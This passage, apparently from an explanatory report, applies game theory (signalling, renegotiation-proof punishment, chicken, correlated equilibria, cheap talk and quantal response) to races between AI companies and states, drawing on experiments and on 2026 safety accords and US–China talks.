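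Heavy spending on computing power may signal an intention to race. Unlike destroyed money, this spending buys something that speeds up development. In the earlier example, destroying 22 ruled out racing by a margin of only 0.56. If the 22 instead bought chips that earned a racing company 0.56 or more, the argument's first step would fail.

Van Damme's model of market entry is probably a better comparison. Two firms consider entering a market that is profitable for either one only if the other stays out. If just one firm can advertise, the expense makes sense only if it intends to enter, so a rival that sees the advertising stays out. If both can advertise, forward induction leaves only one symmetric outcome, in which each firm advertises with probability 1 − c, where c is the cost of advertising as a share of the profit from having the market to itself. When c is 0.2, both firms advertise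 64 per cent of the time, and neither deters the other. Large data centres could play the same role in a race, as a costly signal that rivals should give way.

Holding back a finished product is a better candidate for a signal of caution, because the company visibly loses revenue without speeding up its next model. But rivals have to believe that the delay was deliberate, and one caused by technical trouble may look the same from outside. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support for Dario Amodei's call to pace AI development, but public statements cost much less than holding back a product, so they carry little weight under forward induction.

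### Threats that both sides would rather drop

In the repeated race at p = 0.4, grim trigger deters a breach with the threat of racing for ever. After a breach, however, carrying out the threat gives each company 40.8 per race, when each could have 59, so both would gain by agreeing to forget the breach. But if each company expects to be forgiven immediately, it gains an extra 13.96 from a breach and loses nothing afterwards, so the threat no longer deters breaches.

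Farrell and Maskin proposed a test for this problem in 1989. A subgame perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if the players can never both gain by switching to what the equilibrium prescribes after a different history. Grim trigger fails this test because, after a breach, both players would rather return to the cooperative phase.

A punishment passes the test if it benefits the company that imposes it. Suppose the offender has to play Safe in the next race while the other company plays Unsafe, after which both return to Safe. The offender earns 5.4 in that race and the other company 72.96, so the victim of the breach has no reason to waive the punishment. The offender could refuse and race too, which would raise its payoff from 5.4 to 40.8 but postpone its return to cooperation, at a cost of 53.6 in the following race. It accepts the punishment if the probability of another race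 is at least

35.4/53.6 = 0.660.

Grim trigger needed the probability of another race to be only 0.434. When that probability lies between these two values, joint safety is subgame perfect, but neither arrangement secures it once companies can renegotiate. The new arrangement also has a drawback that the companies' payoffs leave out, because the punishment is a race in which one company develops without precautions.

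Permanent racing passes the weak test because it prescribes the same behaviour after every history, so the equilibrium contains no better continuation to switch to. Farrell and Maskin's strong test also compares an equilibrium with other weakly renegotiation-proof ones. At p = 0.4, it excludes permanent racing if another race is at least 66 per cent likely. At p = 0.6, it excludes permanent racing however unlikely another race is, because joint safety is already an equilibrium of a single race. The strong test therefore favours cooperation, but for much the same reason as payoff dominance. It is also open to the same objection, which is that it assumes two companies will reach and trust a new agreement whenever both would gain from it, even just after one of them has broken the last.

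The threat of permanent racing also appears in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where grim trigger is one way to sustain pacing. In the cases its proof covers, permanent racing gives both firms their lowest equilibrium payoff. This makes it a strong deterrent, but both firms would want to abandon it.

Under the pacing profile, by contrast, firms eventually return to pacing after a breach. In the paper's main example, with an effective hazard of 0.9, suppose one firm has raced ahead until it leads by 0.1 units and is 0.1 units above the safety threshold. Permanent racing is now worth 0.29 times its current profit to each firm. Under the pacing profile, the leader pauses while the laggard catches up, and then both wait for the threshold to reach them. This is worth 0.32 times current profit to the leader and 0.42 times to the laggard, so both prefer it to permanent racing. If the leader has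 built up a lead of more than about 0.22 units in this way, it would rather race for ever.

Replacing the threat doesn't make pacing harder to sustain, since grim trigger can't sustain it at a lower hazard than the replacement can. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the replacement required more patience because only the other firm's reaction deterred a breach. In the pacing model, a firm that races ahead also exposes itself to disaster, so a milder response is enough to deter it.

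None of the race models described so far appears to use forward induction or to check whether its threats would survive renegotiation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers how mechanisms built into AI chips could support international agreements. In its simple model, a breach restarts the race between two blocs, and both lose the reduction in risk that the agreement provided. The paper proposes judging agreements by how little a breach would raise the offender's chance of winning. Renegotiation is another reason to use this measure. After a breach that yields only a small lead, both sides may still gain by letting the laggard catch up and restoring the agreement, but a side that has gained a large lead may prefer to keep racing.

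## Chicken: asymmetric and mixed equilibria

In chicken, each company wants to do the opposite of the other, whereas in a stag hunt both want to make the same choice. A selection rule for chicken therefore has to predict which company will give way. The game takes its name from a contest between two drivers who head straight for each other. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both may die.

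The two-strategy race game is not a game of chicken at any level of setback risk, so this example uses different payoffs. The first number in each cell is the company's own payoff and the second is its rival's.

| Own choice | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Unsafe | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A company gains 1 by racing if its rival plays Safe, but loses 2 by racing if its rival races. The game therefore has two pure equilibria. In each, one company races and earns 7 while the other plays Safe and earns 2. Payoff dominance selects neither equilibrium, because each company prefers the one in which it races. Risk dominance also selects neither, because the product of the deviation losses is 1 × 2 in both.

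The game also has a mixed equilibrium. If the rival races with probability r, the expected payoff is 6 − 4r from playing Safe and 7 − 7r from racing. These are equal when r is 1/3. In equilibrium, each company therefore races with probability 1/3 and has an expected payoff of about 4.67. The probability that both race is 1/9.

### Why a shared disaster is not enough

A race is a game of chicken if a developer does better by racing alone than under joint safety, but better by giving way to a racing rival than by racing too. Even a disaster that hits everybody usually doesn't guarantee the second condition.

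Suppose winning is worth 10, losing 4 and a disaster 0 to both companies. Barring a disaster, a company that races alone is sure to win, and companies that make the same choice each have an even chance, so joint safety is worth 7 to each. If a lone racer causes a disaster 10 per cent of the time, its expected payoff is 9 and the safe company's is 3.6. Choosing safety is then the better reply to a racing rival only if joint racing is worth less than 3.6. This requires a risk of disaster above about 49 per cent when both race, whereas two independent risks of 10 per cent give a combined risk of only 19 per cent.

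Other values don't make the race a game of chicken either, as long as the two risks are equal and independent. Let W be the value of winning, L the value of losing and s the probability that one racer avoids a disaster. Racing alone beats joint safety if s is above (W + L)/2W, and giving way beats joint racing if s is below 2L/(W + L). Both can hold only if 4WL is larger than (W + L)², which is impossible. In this setup, a race becomes chicken only if a second racer adds more danger than the risk of its own accidents, perhaps because both companies cut more corners under pressure or attack each other's projects.

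*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) models a shared catastrophe that never produces chicken. Each player chooses how far to restrain its technology, and the risk depends only on the least restrained player. A player facing a reckless rival therefore can't reduce the danger by being careful, and being careful lowers its own chance of winning. In every pure equilibrium all players choose the same level of restraint, and it is always an equilibrium for all of them to choose none. Only the player who most values winning determines which levels are equilibria, however much the others fear catastrophe.

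*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. UChicago Harris (2026), the school of public policy where two of the three researchers work, explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. It also reports that if one firm credibly commits to going slower and more safely, its competitors should slow down too, whereas in chicken they would speed up.

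Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model how firms' equilibrium balance between speed and safety changes with market structure, resources and commitments. Their results don't depend on a rule for deciding which firm gives way. Fudenberg and Koh group this model with the static race of Armstrong and colleagues, to which it adds market structure.

### The disaster that symmetry adds

Modellers often look only for symmetric equilibria, and the only symmetric equilibrium in chicken is the mixed one. Exactly one company races in each pure equilibrium, so the 1/9 probability that both race comes entirely from the restriction to symmetric equilibria.

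The restriction is reasonable if nothing distinguishes the companies, because neither can tell which should give way. It also doesn't always make the forecast more alarming. In the mixed equilibrium, both companies play Safe four-ninths of the time, which never happens in the pure equilibria. If a lone racer causes a disaster 10 per cent of the time and two racers do so 50 per cent of the time, the overall risk is 10 per cent in all three equilibria. The mixed equilibrium is more dangerous only if a joint race is more than five times as dangerous as a lone one.

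*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) applies a similar restriction to a race between two states. The states gradually learn about a military technology, and in each period they decide whether to deploy it and how powerful a version to deploy. A more powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where the enmity e lies between 0 and 1. A disaster gives each state −1, so losing is better than disaster, as chicken requires.

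Stafford and colleagues solve for symmetric, pure-strategy Markov perfect equilibria. A leader and a laggard may behave differently, but two states with the same knowledge must make the same choice. These restrictions exclude equilibria in which one of two states with equal knowledge gives way and equilibria in which they randomise. Stafford and colleagues suggest studying both types in future work.

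When several equilibria remain, they report the one with the lowest risk of disaster, which is also a selection rule. They acknowledge that real rivals may fail to coordinate on it. In their calculations, the choice of equilibrium matters most when the temptation to take risks is moderate. Each state then holds back only if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt.

The rule of reporting the safest equilibrium affects one of their main findings, that making a technology safer can increase the overall danger because states deploy versions they would otherwise have held back. In their example with low enmity, an equilibrium with a cautious laggard appears once the disaster risk of the laggard's only available version reaches about 17 per cent. Under this rule, the overall danger falls at that point. If the more dangerous equilibrium still exists there, states that expect the worst of each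 other might hold back only at a higher risk.

### Whose fear matters

Suppose each company's payoff when both race falls from 0 to −d. In the mixed equilibrium, each company then races with probability 1/(3 + d).

| Cost of joint racing (d) | Each company races | Both race | Expected cost of joint racing | Each company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 11.1% | 0 | 4.67 |
| 1 | 25% | 6.3% | 0.063 | 5.00 |
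| 3 | 16.7% | 2.8% | 0.083 | 5.33 |
| 7 | 10% | 1% | 0.070 | 5.60 |

Both companies are better off when the potential disaster is worse, because each faces a racing rival less often. The expected loss from joint racing rises until d reaches 3 and then falls.

If the cost rises from 0 to 3 for only one company, that company still races a third of the time, but its rival's probability of racing falls from one-third to one-sixth. This happens because each company's probability of racing has to leave its rival indifferent between racing and not racing, so it depends on the rival's payoffs and not on its own. The payoff of the company with the higher cost rises to 5.33, and its rival's stays at 4.67.

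Risk dominance selects the equilibrium in which the more frightened company plays Safe and its rival races, as most people would expect. The deviation losses there are 5 for the frightened company and 1 for its rival, a product of 5. In the other pure equilibrium they are 1 and 2, a product of 2. Gradual adjustment leads to the same equilibrium as risk dominance. Just after the cost rises, while the rival still races a third of the time, the frightened company expects 4.67 from Safe and 3.67 from racing, so it plays Safe. The rival's best response is then to race.

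Experiments also cast doubt on the mixed equilibrium's prediction. *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) tested a game whose only equilibrium is mixed. Raising one of a player's payoffs from 80 to 320 should in theory have left that player choosing each option half the time, but 96 per cent chose the option with the larger payoff. The game wasn't chicken, but it tested the same principle.

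### What it means to randomise

A board of directors seems unlikely to decide at random whether to skip safety tests. A company that is indifferent between two choices also has no particular reason to pick each with the exact probability that keeps its rival indifferent.

John Harsanyi offered another interpretation in 1973, now known as purification. Suppose racing is worth up to 0.1 more or less to each company than the matrix shows, with every value in that range equally likely, and each company knows only its own exact value. In the symmetric equilibrium, a company races if racing is worth at least 0.031 more to it than the matrix shows, which happens 34 per cent of the time. Neither company randomises, but each looks unpredictable to the other. As the private differences shrink, the probability of racing approaches one-third.

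Purification makes the mixed equilibrium more plausible but doesn't select it, because the same private differences also allow an equilibrium in which one company always races and the other always gives way.

The probabilities can also describe shares of a population. If many developers meet at random and copy those who do well, racing spreads when fewer than a third of them race and declines when more do. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) tested this idea in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, using the hawk-dove game, biologists' name for chicken. When all subjects belonged to one population, behaviour settled close to the mixed equilibrium. When members of one group met only members of another, play moved towards an equilibrium in which one group was aggressive and the other gave way. Two leading AI companies that know each other are more like the two separate groups, so a model that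 allows only the mixed equilibrium may describe them poorly.

### Who gives way

Companies in chicken have a reason to commit to racing before their rivals do, but the power to commit helps a company only if its rival lacks it or is slower to use it. Suppose both companies must decide at the same moment whether to announce a binding commitment to race. If only one commits, the other gives way. If neither does, they play the mixed equilibrium. In the symmetric equilibrium of this larger game, each company commits with a probability of 54 per cent. The chance of a joint race rises from 11 to 31 per cent, and each company's expected payoff falls from 4.67 to 3.23.

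Reputation works similarly. A company gives way if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to race, so a reputation for recklessness is useful. In a stag hunt the same reputation is harmful, because it leads the rival to race too. An executive therefore has to know which game the company is in before deciding whether to sound tough or cautious.

*The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) showed that animals can settle such conflicts by their roles, as when the owner of a territory fights and the intruder retreats. The role doesn't have to affect the payoffs. Suppose two companies are equally likely to be ahead, and they follow the convention that whoever is ahead races and whoever is behind plays Safe. Each earns 4.5 on average. A company that instead plays the mixed strategy, racing a third of the time, earns only 3.83 against one that follows the convention,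 so the convention is stable. The convention can also spread among companies that play the mixed strategy, even though they earn 4.67 when they all play it.

The opposite convention, in which the company ahead gives way, is just as stable with these payoffs. Either convention fails if the companies disagree about who is ahead, as they easily could when one has the better model and the other has more computing power. A shared signal, such as a mediator's recommendation, could assign the roles instead. OpenAI set out its own convention in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first.

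The company that is behind doesn't always give way to the leader. Stafford and colleagues find that a laggard waits if enmity is moderate or its technology is weak. If enmity is high and its technology is good enough to win, the laggard deploys an unsafe version. In that case, the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up. Falling behind also made volunteers more likely to choose Unsafe in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, although that wasn't a game of chicken.

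A regulator can avoid the question of who gives way by fining firms that race. In the matrix, Safe is already the better reply to a racer, and racing gains a firm only 1 when its rival plays Safe, so any fine above 1 makes Safe the better choice whatever the rival does. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, reaches a related conclusion in a model where firms can wait or rush. The race there stops only if developers bear the losses from ruin themselves, and Tan calculates how much private liability that would take.

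### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States can already threaten one another's AI projects, for example with cyberattacks, and the paper proposes building a stable arrangement on that vulnerability. It compares this deterrence to mutual assured destruction, in which the threat of nuclear retaliation discourages escalation.

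Whether the game is chicken depends on what happens after sabotage. Suppose one state starts a project that would give it a decisive advantage, and its rival must either tolerate the project or attack it. If an attack would lead to a war worth 0 to both, the rival prefers to accept 2, so its threat to attack is not credible and the project goes ahead. These are chicken payoffs, and each state would want to convince the other that it will not back down. But if a cyberattack would stop the project without a war and leave the attacker with 5 and the other state with 4, the rival would attack. The game is then no longer chicken, and deterrence works because the first state prefers the 6 it gets from mutual restraint.

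Deterrence also requires that a state not sabotage a rival that holds back. In Root's one-shot prisoner's dilemma, deterrence fails because a state benefits from sabotage even when its rival has held back.

A Lowy Institute article objects that nuclear logic doesn't apply to AGI, because the first state to get it would gain so much, and the loser would suffer so badly, that each would rush out an unsafe system to keep the other from deploying first. In the matrix, this would lower the payoff for giving way from 2 to below 0, which turns chicken into a prisoner's dilemma. It would also make the threat of sabotage more credible, because a state that expects defeat to be fatal has a strong reason to attack a rival's project. The objection is therefore strongest when a state can finish its project before its rival notices, or when sabotage would not stop the project.

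## Correlated equilibrium, mediators and international institutions

In chicken, a shared signal can decide who gives way. Suppose the two companies toss a coin in public. On heads the first races and the second plays Safe, and on tails they swap roles. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, because both outcomes are Nash equilibria. Each earns 7 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 4.5. This is slightly less than the 4.67 they would average in the mixed equilibrium, but the companies never race at the same time.

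In 1974 Robert Aumann showed that private signals can do better than a coin flip. A mediator draws one of the four outcomes at random, with probabilities that both companies know, and privately recommends to each company its own part of that outcome. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if each company does best by following its recommendation when it expects the other to do the same. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so the concept adds possible predictions and removes none. The mediator selects an equilibrium by choosing the probabilities.

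### Advice that both companies want to follow

Let s be the probability that the mediator recommends Safe to both companies, u that it recommends racing only to the first, v that it recommends racing only to the second, and w that it recommends racing to both. If the first company receives the recommendation to race, its expected payoff in the chicken matrix is proportional to 7u if it races and to 6u + 2w if it plays Safe. It therefore obeys if

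u ≥ 2w.

If it receives the recommendation to play Safe, the comparison is between 6s + 2v for obeying and 7s for racing, so it obeys if

2v ≥ s.

The second company's conditions are the same with u and v exchanged. Game theorists call these four inequalities obedience conditions.

Joint safety has the highest total payoff, so the best plan that treats both companies alike makes s as large as the conditions allow. This gives s = 1/2, u = v = 1/4 and w = 0. The companies play Safe together half the time, each races alone a quarter of the time, and they never race together. Each earns 5.25 on average. If a lone racer causes a disaster 10 per cent of the time and two racers cause one 50 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, the overall risk is 5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in every Nash equilibrium.

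The plan works only if the recommendations stay private. A company told to play Safe thinks there is a one-third chance that its rival will race, which is just enough to deter it from racing too. If the mediator published both recommendations, each company would race whenever both were told to play Safe. With public signals, two equally treated companies can earn at most 4.67 each, the payoff of the mixed equilibrium. If only one company could read both messages, it would race every time the mediator recommended Safe to its rival. It would then earn 5.75 and its rival 3.25, and one of them would always be racing.

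Such a mediator is hard to imagine in AI policy because it would sometimes have to advise a company to develop without precautions, and no safety institute is likely to do that. The advice is necessary because the other company stays careful only if its rival might be racing.

A mediator can also do harm. If it recommends racing to both companies 20 per cent of the time and to exactly one of them otherwise, neither gains by disobeying, but each earns only 3.6 on average. *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game* (Mitsche, Saad and Saia, 2013) cites a game with two players and two strategies in which the worst correlated equilibrium costs the players twice as much as the worst Nash equilibrium.

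Aumann argued in 1987 that rational players who start from the same prior beliefs will play a correlated equilibrium without a mediator, whatever private information they later receive. Faruk Gul objected in 1998 that shared priors are hard to justify. AI companies that have read the same evidence and still disagree about the danger probably don't share priors.

### Whether people obey

Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, tested four sets of recommendations in a game of chicken. Subjects earned 7 each if both were cautious and nothing if both were aggressive. If only one was aggressive, that subject earned 9 and the other earned 3. Opponents changed between rounds, and all subjects knew the probabilities behind the recommendations.

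| Recommendations | Both cautious | One aggressive | Both aggressive | Average payoff if both obey | Correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 33% | 67% | 0% | 6.33 | Yes |
| "Nash" (a coin toss) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6 | Yes |
| "Bad" | 0% | 80% | 20% | 4.8 | Yes |
| "Very good" | 80% | 20% | 0% | 6.8 | No |

Without recommendations, subjects behaved roughly as the mixed equilibrium predicts, which yields an expected payoff of 5.4. They were more likely to follow the "good" and "Nash" recommendations than the "very good" and "bad" ones. The "very good" plan fails because a subject advised to be cautious can be 89 per cent sure that the opponent got the same advice, and expects 8 from being aggressive but 6.56 from obeying. The "bad" plan satisfies every obedience condition, yet subjects were reluctant to follow it. So a mediator's advice has to offer higher payoffs than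 the equilibria the players could reach without it, which gives some protection against bad mediators.

People do not always follow recommendations, even good ones. Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, tried to induce a correlated equilibrium that gives each player a payoff of about 31, in a game whose mixed equilibrium gives 20.4. According to Duffy and Feltovich, subjects followed roughly 80 per cent of the recommendations and earned well above 20.4.

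In the race version of chicken, the same rate of obedience would bring almost no benefit. If each company disobeys the mediator at random a fifth of the time, the best plan leads to a joint race 10 per cent of the time and an average payoff of 4.65, almost exactly what the mixed equilibrium gives without a mediator.

Cason and Sharma also had subjects play against robots that always followed the recommendations. Subjects then followed them too, even when another person received the robot's earnings. Subjects playing against humans therefore seem to disobey because they doubt the other player will obey, not because they dislike unequal payoffs.

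### The same mediator in other games

A mediator who only gives advice can't help in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In the two-strategy race at p = 0.4, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so a company advised to play Safe will race anyway, and joint racing is the only correlated equilibrium.

In a stag hunt the mediator doesn't need secrecy or chance, because joint safety is already an equilibrium and no outcome is better for either company. At p = 0.6, a public recommendation to play Safe works if each company thinks the other is at least 67.8 per cent likely to comply. If each expected the other to comply as often as Cason and Sharma's subjects did, 80 per cent of the time, a recommendation would be enough at any setback risk of 0.565 or more, whereas risk dominance selects Safe only from 0.660. With five companies at p = 0.6, if a single racer could spoil the result for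 the rest, each company would have to be about 91 per cent sure that each of the others would comply.

### Promises that careful and reckless companies both make

Without a mediator, companies could promise each other to play Safe. Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that such a promise can be worthless even when keeping it is an equilibrium. At p = 0.6, a company earns more if its rival plays Safe, whether it plans to play Safe or race. It would therefore promise to play Safe in either case, so its rival can't infer its plan from the promise. Harsanyi wrote in 1995 that this argument had convinced him to give up payoff dominance as a selection criterion.

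Joseph Farrell had already argued in 1988 that the order of decisions matters. Aumann's argument is compelling if a company decides what to do before deciding what to say, but less clear if it speaks first. If a company promises to play Safe and expects its rival to believe the promise, it does best to keep it, since Safe is the best reply to Safe. In 1996, Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted the force of Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would still do a good deal to help players reach the better equilibrium.

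Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, compared two stag hunts with 160 subjects in Manchester. Both players announced their intentions by computer before choosing. In one game, a player who chose the safer option earned the same whatever the partner did and so had no motive to mislead. In the other, that player earned more if the partner took the riskier, cooperative option. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, ran a similar test in Barcelona with 252 people, but only one player in each pair sent a message, on a paper form. In one version, the sender had to choose an action before writing the message.

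| Experiment | Pairs reaching the better equilibrium without talk | With talk |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, no motive to mislead | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, motive to mislead | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness, message before action | 16% | 86% |
| Charness, action before message | 13% | 38% |

The Manchester results support Aumann. When both players had announced the cooperative choice, more than 96 per cent made it in the game that gave them no motive to mislead, but fewer than half did in the game that gave them one. The first Barcelona result contradicts him, since all of Charness's stag hunts gave senders a motive to mislead. When Charness repeated the test with the Manchester payoffs, 84 per cent of pairs still reached the better equilibrium. He suggests that one-way messages, paper forms or a different group of students may explain the gap. His last result fits Farrell's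 point about the order of decisions. In that version, two of the six groups cooperated almost completely and two hardly cooperated.

One of Charness's games has a switching belief of two-thirds, almost the same as the race at p = 0.6. In that game, talk raised joint cooperation from 21 to 84 per cent. But the motive to mislead is stronger in the race. A racing company gains 21.44 when its rival turns careful, about twice the 10.36 it would gain by also being careful, while in Charness's game both amounts are 10. And a company that announces restraint after buying the chips for its next model is like the senders who acted before sending their message.

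Charness also tested a prisoner's dilemma, in which senders promised to cooperate 79 per cent of the time but subjects cooperated in 10 per cent of their choices. How far an executive's public promise can be trusted therefore depends on whether the companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, and the promise itself doesn't help observers tell which.

### Mediators that act for the players

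Mitsche and colleagues distinguish mediators who only give advice from more powerful ones who can act for any player who authorizes them. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the theory of this second kind in the 2000s. Such a mediator can solve even a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose each company in the race at p = 0.4 can sign up to have a mediator choose for it. If both sign up, the mediator plays Safe for both. If only one does, the mediator races on its behalf. A company whose rival has signed up earns 59 by signing up too and at most 40.8 by staying out. If its rival stays out, signing up has the same result as racing. So signing up is never worse than racing and sometimes better. It is still a Nash equilibrium for neither company to sign up, but a company that sees any chance of its rival signing up has no reason to stay out.

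The mediator succeeds because its action for one company depends on whether the other has joined. A binding promise to obey an adviser would not be enough. Each company has only two choices, so one that refuses to promise and always races behaves differently from an obedient one only when the advice is Safe. A company therefore refuses to promise in exactly the cases in which it would have disobeyed the advice.

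The closest political equivalent is a treaty that takes effect only once every important state has ratified it. But ratification leaves each state in charge of its own laboratories, and at p = 0.4 a company that secretly took back control after both had signed would gain 13.96. The mediator therefore has to control what the companies do, perhaps through chips that enforce an agreed limit, and there must be no hidden project outside its reach.

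States may also distrust any outsider with that much power. If the mediator would only give advice, they can avoid relying on an outsider. Mitsche and colleagues describe earlier work on an algorithm that lets a group of players simulate a mediator by exchanging messages, even if some of them try to disrupt it.

### Institutions as focal points

Most international institutions can make one agreement stand out from others, though they can't act for states or give them secret advice. Schelling called an option that stands out in this way a focal point. He developed his theory with the first nuclear arms race in mind, according to the scientific background to his Nobel Prize (2005).

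Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast applied the idea to the European Community in 1993. Governments wanted a common market and could have organised it in several ways. In 1979 the European Court of Justice had ruled that a product lawfully sold in one member state could generally be sold in the others. Garrett and Weingast argued that this ruling gave governments a principle to coordinate on, and that the other ways of organising the market lacked one.

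Stephen Krasner drew a different lesson in 1991 from agreements on radio frequencies, satellites and telecommunications. States agreed that they needed common rules but disagreed about which ones, and their relative power determined which rules they adopted. Strong states could decide who took part or who moved first, or change what the others stood to gain.

Each account suits a different game. In the stag hunt, both companies prefer joint safety, so an institution only has to lead each to expect the other to choose it. In chicken, one side gets 7 and the other 2, and a focal point that assigns the 2 to a powerful state is unlikely to last.

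James Fearon pointed out in 1998 that states have to bargain over an agreement before anyone can enforce it, and that a long future makes enforcement easier but bargaining harder. Cheating becomes less attractive, as in the repeated race, but the terms matter more. In chicken, the side that races gets 5 more per race than the side that gives way. If a settlement lasts as long as the race is repeated, the expected advantage adds up to 10 when another race is 50 per cent likely each time, and to 50 when it is 90 per cent likely. A longer future therefore gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms, and both may race while they wait.

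### Beliefs, information and payoffs in the agreements of 2026

An agreement can change developers' expectations of each other, what they can observe, or their payoffs. In a stag hunt, changing expectations can be enough for cooperation. Better observation helps if developers can respond to each other during the race. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, neither helps unless payoffs also change.

Dario Amodei's call in September 2026 to pace AI development, and other executives' support for it, could change only expectations. Aumann's objection applies to the call because a company that intended to race would also want its rivals to slow down.

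The White House accord of the same month goes further, with voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December, administration officials and the companies set dates for these commitments, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce a process for internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

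Common dates help companies coordinate, because each knows what the others have promised and when. The accord's effect on observation depends on who sees the audits, and the terms that CNA reports include no duty to share an auditor's findings with competitors. An auditor who reports only to a company's own board may make that company safer, but rivals learn little from the audit. Evaluators who worked inside each company and could publish what they saw would do more to help rivals notice a breach quickly. The length of that delay determines whether pacing can last when the danger is moderate.

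The accord barely changes payoffs, except by adding the embarrassment of breaking a public promise. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering binding rules. In the race at p = 0.4, a fine of 13.96 for racing would make joint safety an equilibrium, and a fine above 35.4 would rule out racing.

In late September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue about AI risks and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to statements from both governments quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the talks also aimed to share good practice in testing advanced models, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports. These measures all involve sharing information. An incident channel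 could help a state tell an accident from an attack, which matters if states deter each other by threatening sabotage, but it would not show whether the other side is racing. Shared testing methods could help the two governments agree more closely on how great the danger is, and therefore on which game they are playing.

Bessent also said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. An unwritten understanding is a poor focal point because each side's officers and engineers have to guess what the other side thinks it covers.

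Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This changes payoffs, but it could increase or reduce safety. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, states compete less when one is far ahead, but in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players who fell behind took more risks.

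## Quantal response and level-k reasoning

Most of the selection rules so far assume that companies never pick the worse option and that they predict each other correctly. Quantal response equilibrium lets companies make errors, though they still know how often their rivals err. Level-k reasoning lets companies hold mistaken beliefs about their rivals, though they still choose the best reply to those beliefs. At p = 0.6, where the race has two equilibria, both theories can give a single forecast. Whether that forecast is caution or racing depends on what the modeller assumes about a player who ignores payoffs or rivals.

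### Errors that depend on their cost

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed that players choose better options more often, but not always, and expect others to do the same. In the usual version, called logit, a company plays Safe with probability

1/(1 + e^(−λD)),

where D is how much more it expects from Safe than from Unsafe. The precision λ measures how strongly payoffs guide the choice. At λ = 0 the company tosses a coin, and as λ grows its choice approaches a best reply. At λ = 0.05, a company that expects 20 more from one option picks it 73 per cent of the time, and one that expects 50 more picks it 92 per cent of the time. Cheap errors are therefore common and expensive ones rare. The imitation models use the same curve, but there a developer compares its earnings with another developer's instead of comparing its own two options.

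In equilibrium, companies' beliefs about each other have to be right. If both play Safe with probability x at p = 0.6, then D is 32.16x − 21.8, and x must satisfy

x = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(32.16x − 21.8))).

When the precision λ is 0.05, the only solution is x = 0.384, so each company races 62 per cent of the time. With the same precision and p = 0.9, each company races 11 per cent of the time.

In this theory, racing falls gradually as penalties rise. At p = 0.6, a fine of 5 for racing is too small to change which equilibrium is risk-dominant, but at λ = 0.05 it lowers the rate of racing from 62 to 52 per cent. Even with a fine of 21.8, which is enough to remove the racing equilibrium, companies still race 22 per cent of the time.

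None of the AI race models described so far appears to use quantal response or level-k reasoning, so the figures here come from applying the theories directly. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) uses quantal response in a model of rival AI providers, but only for the user who consults them, and the providers don't choose between speed and safety.

### From random play to the risk-dominant equilibrium

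When λ is zero, the only equilibrium has both companies choosing Safe and Unsafe with equal probability. As λ rises, a continuous path of equilibria, called the principal branch, leads away from that point. At p = 0.6, Unsafe is the better reply to a rival that plays each action half the time, so both companies begin to race slightly more than half the time. This makes Safe even less attractive, and racing becomes more common.

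| Setback risk p | Racing at λ = 0.05 | Racing at λ = 0.2 (principal branch) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 83% | 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 62% | 98.6% |
| 0.7 | 41% | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 0.01% |

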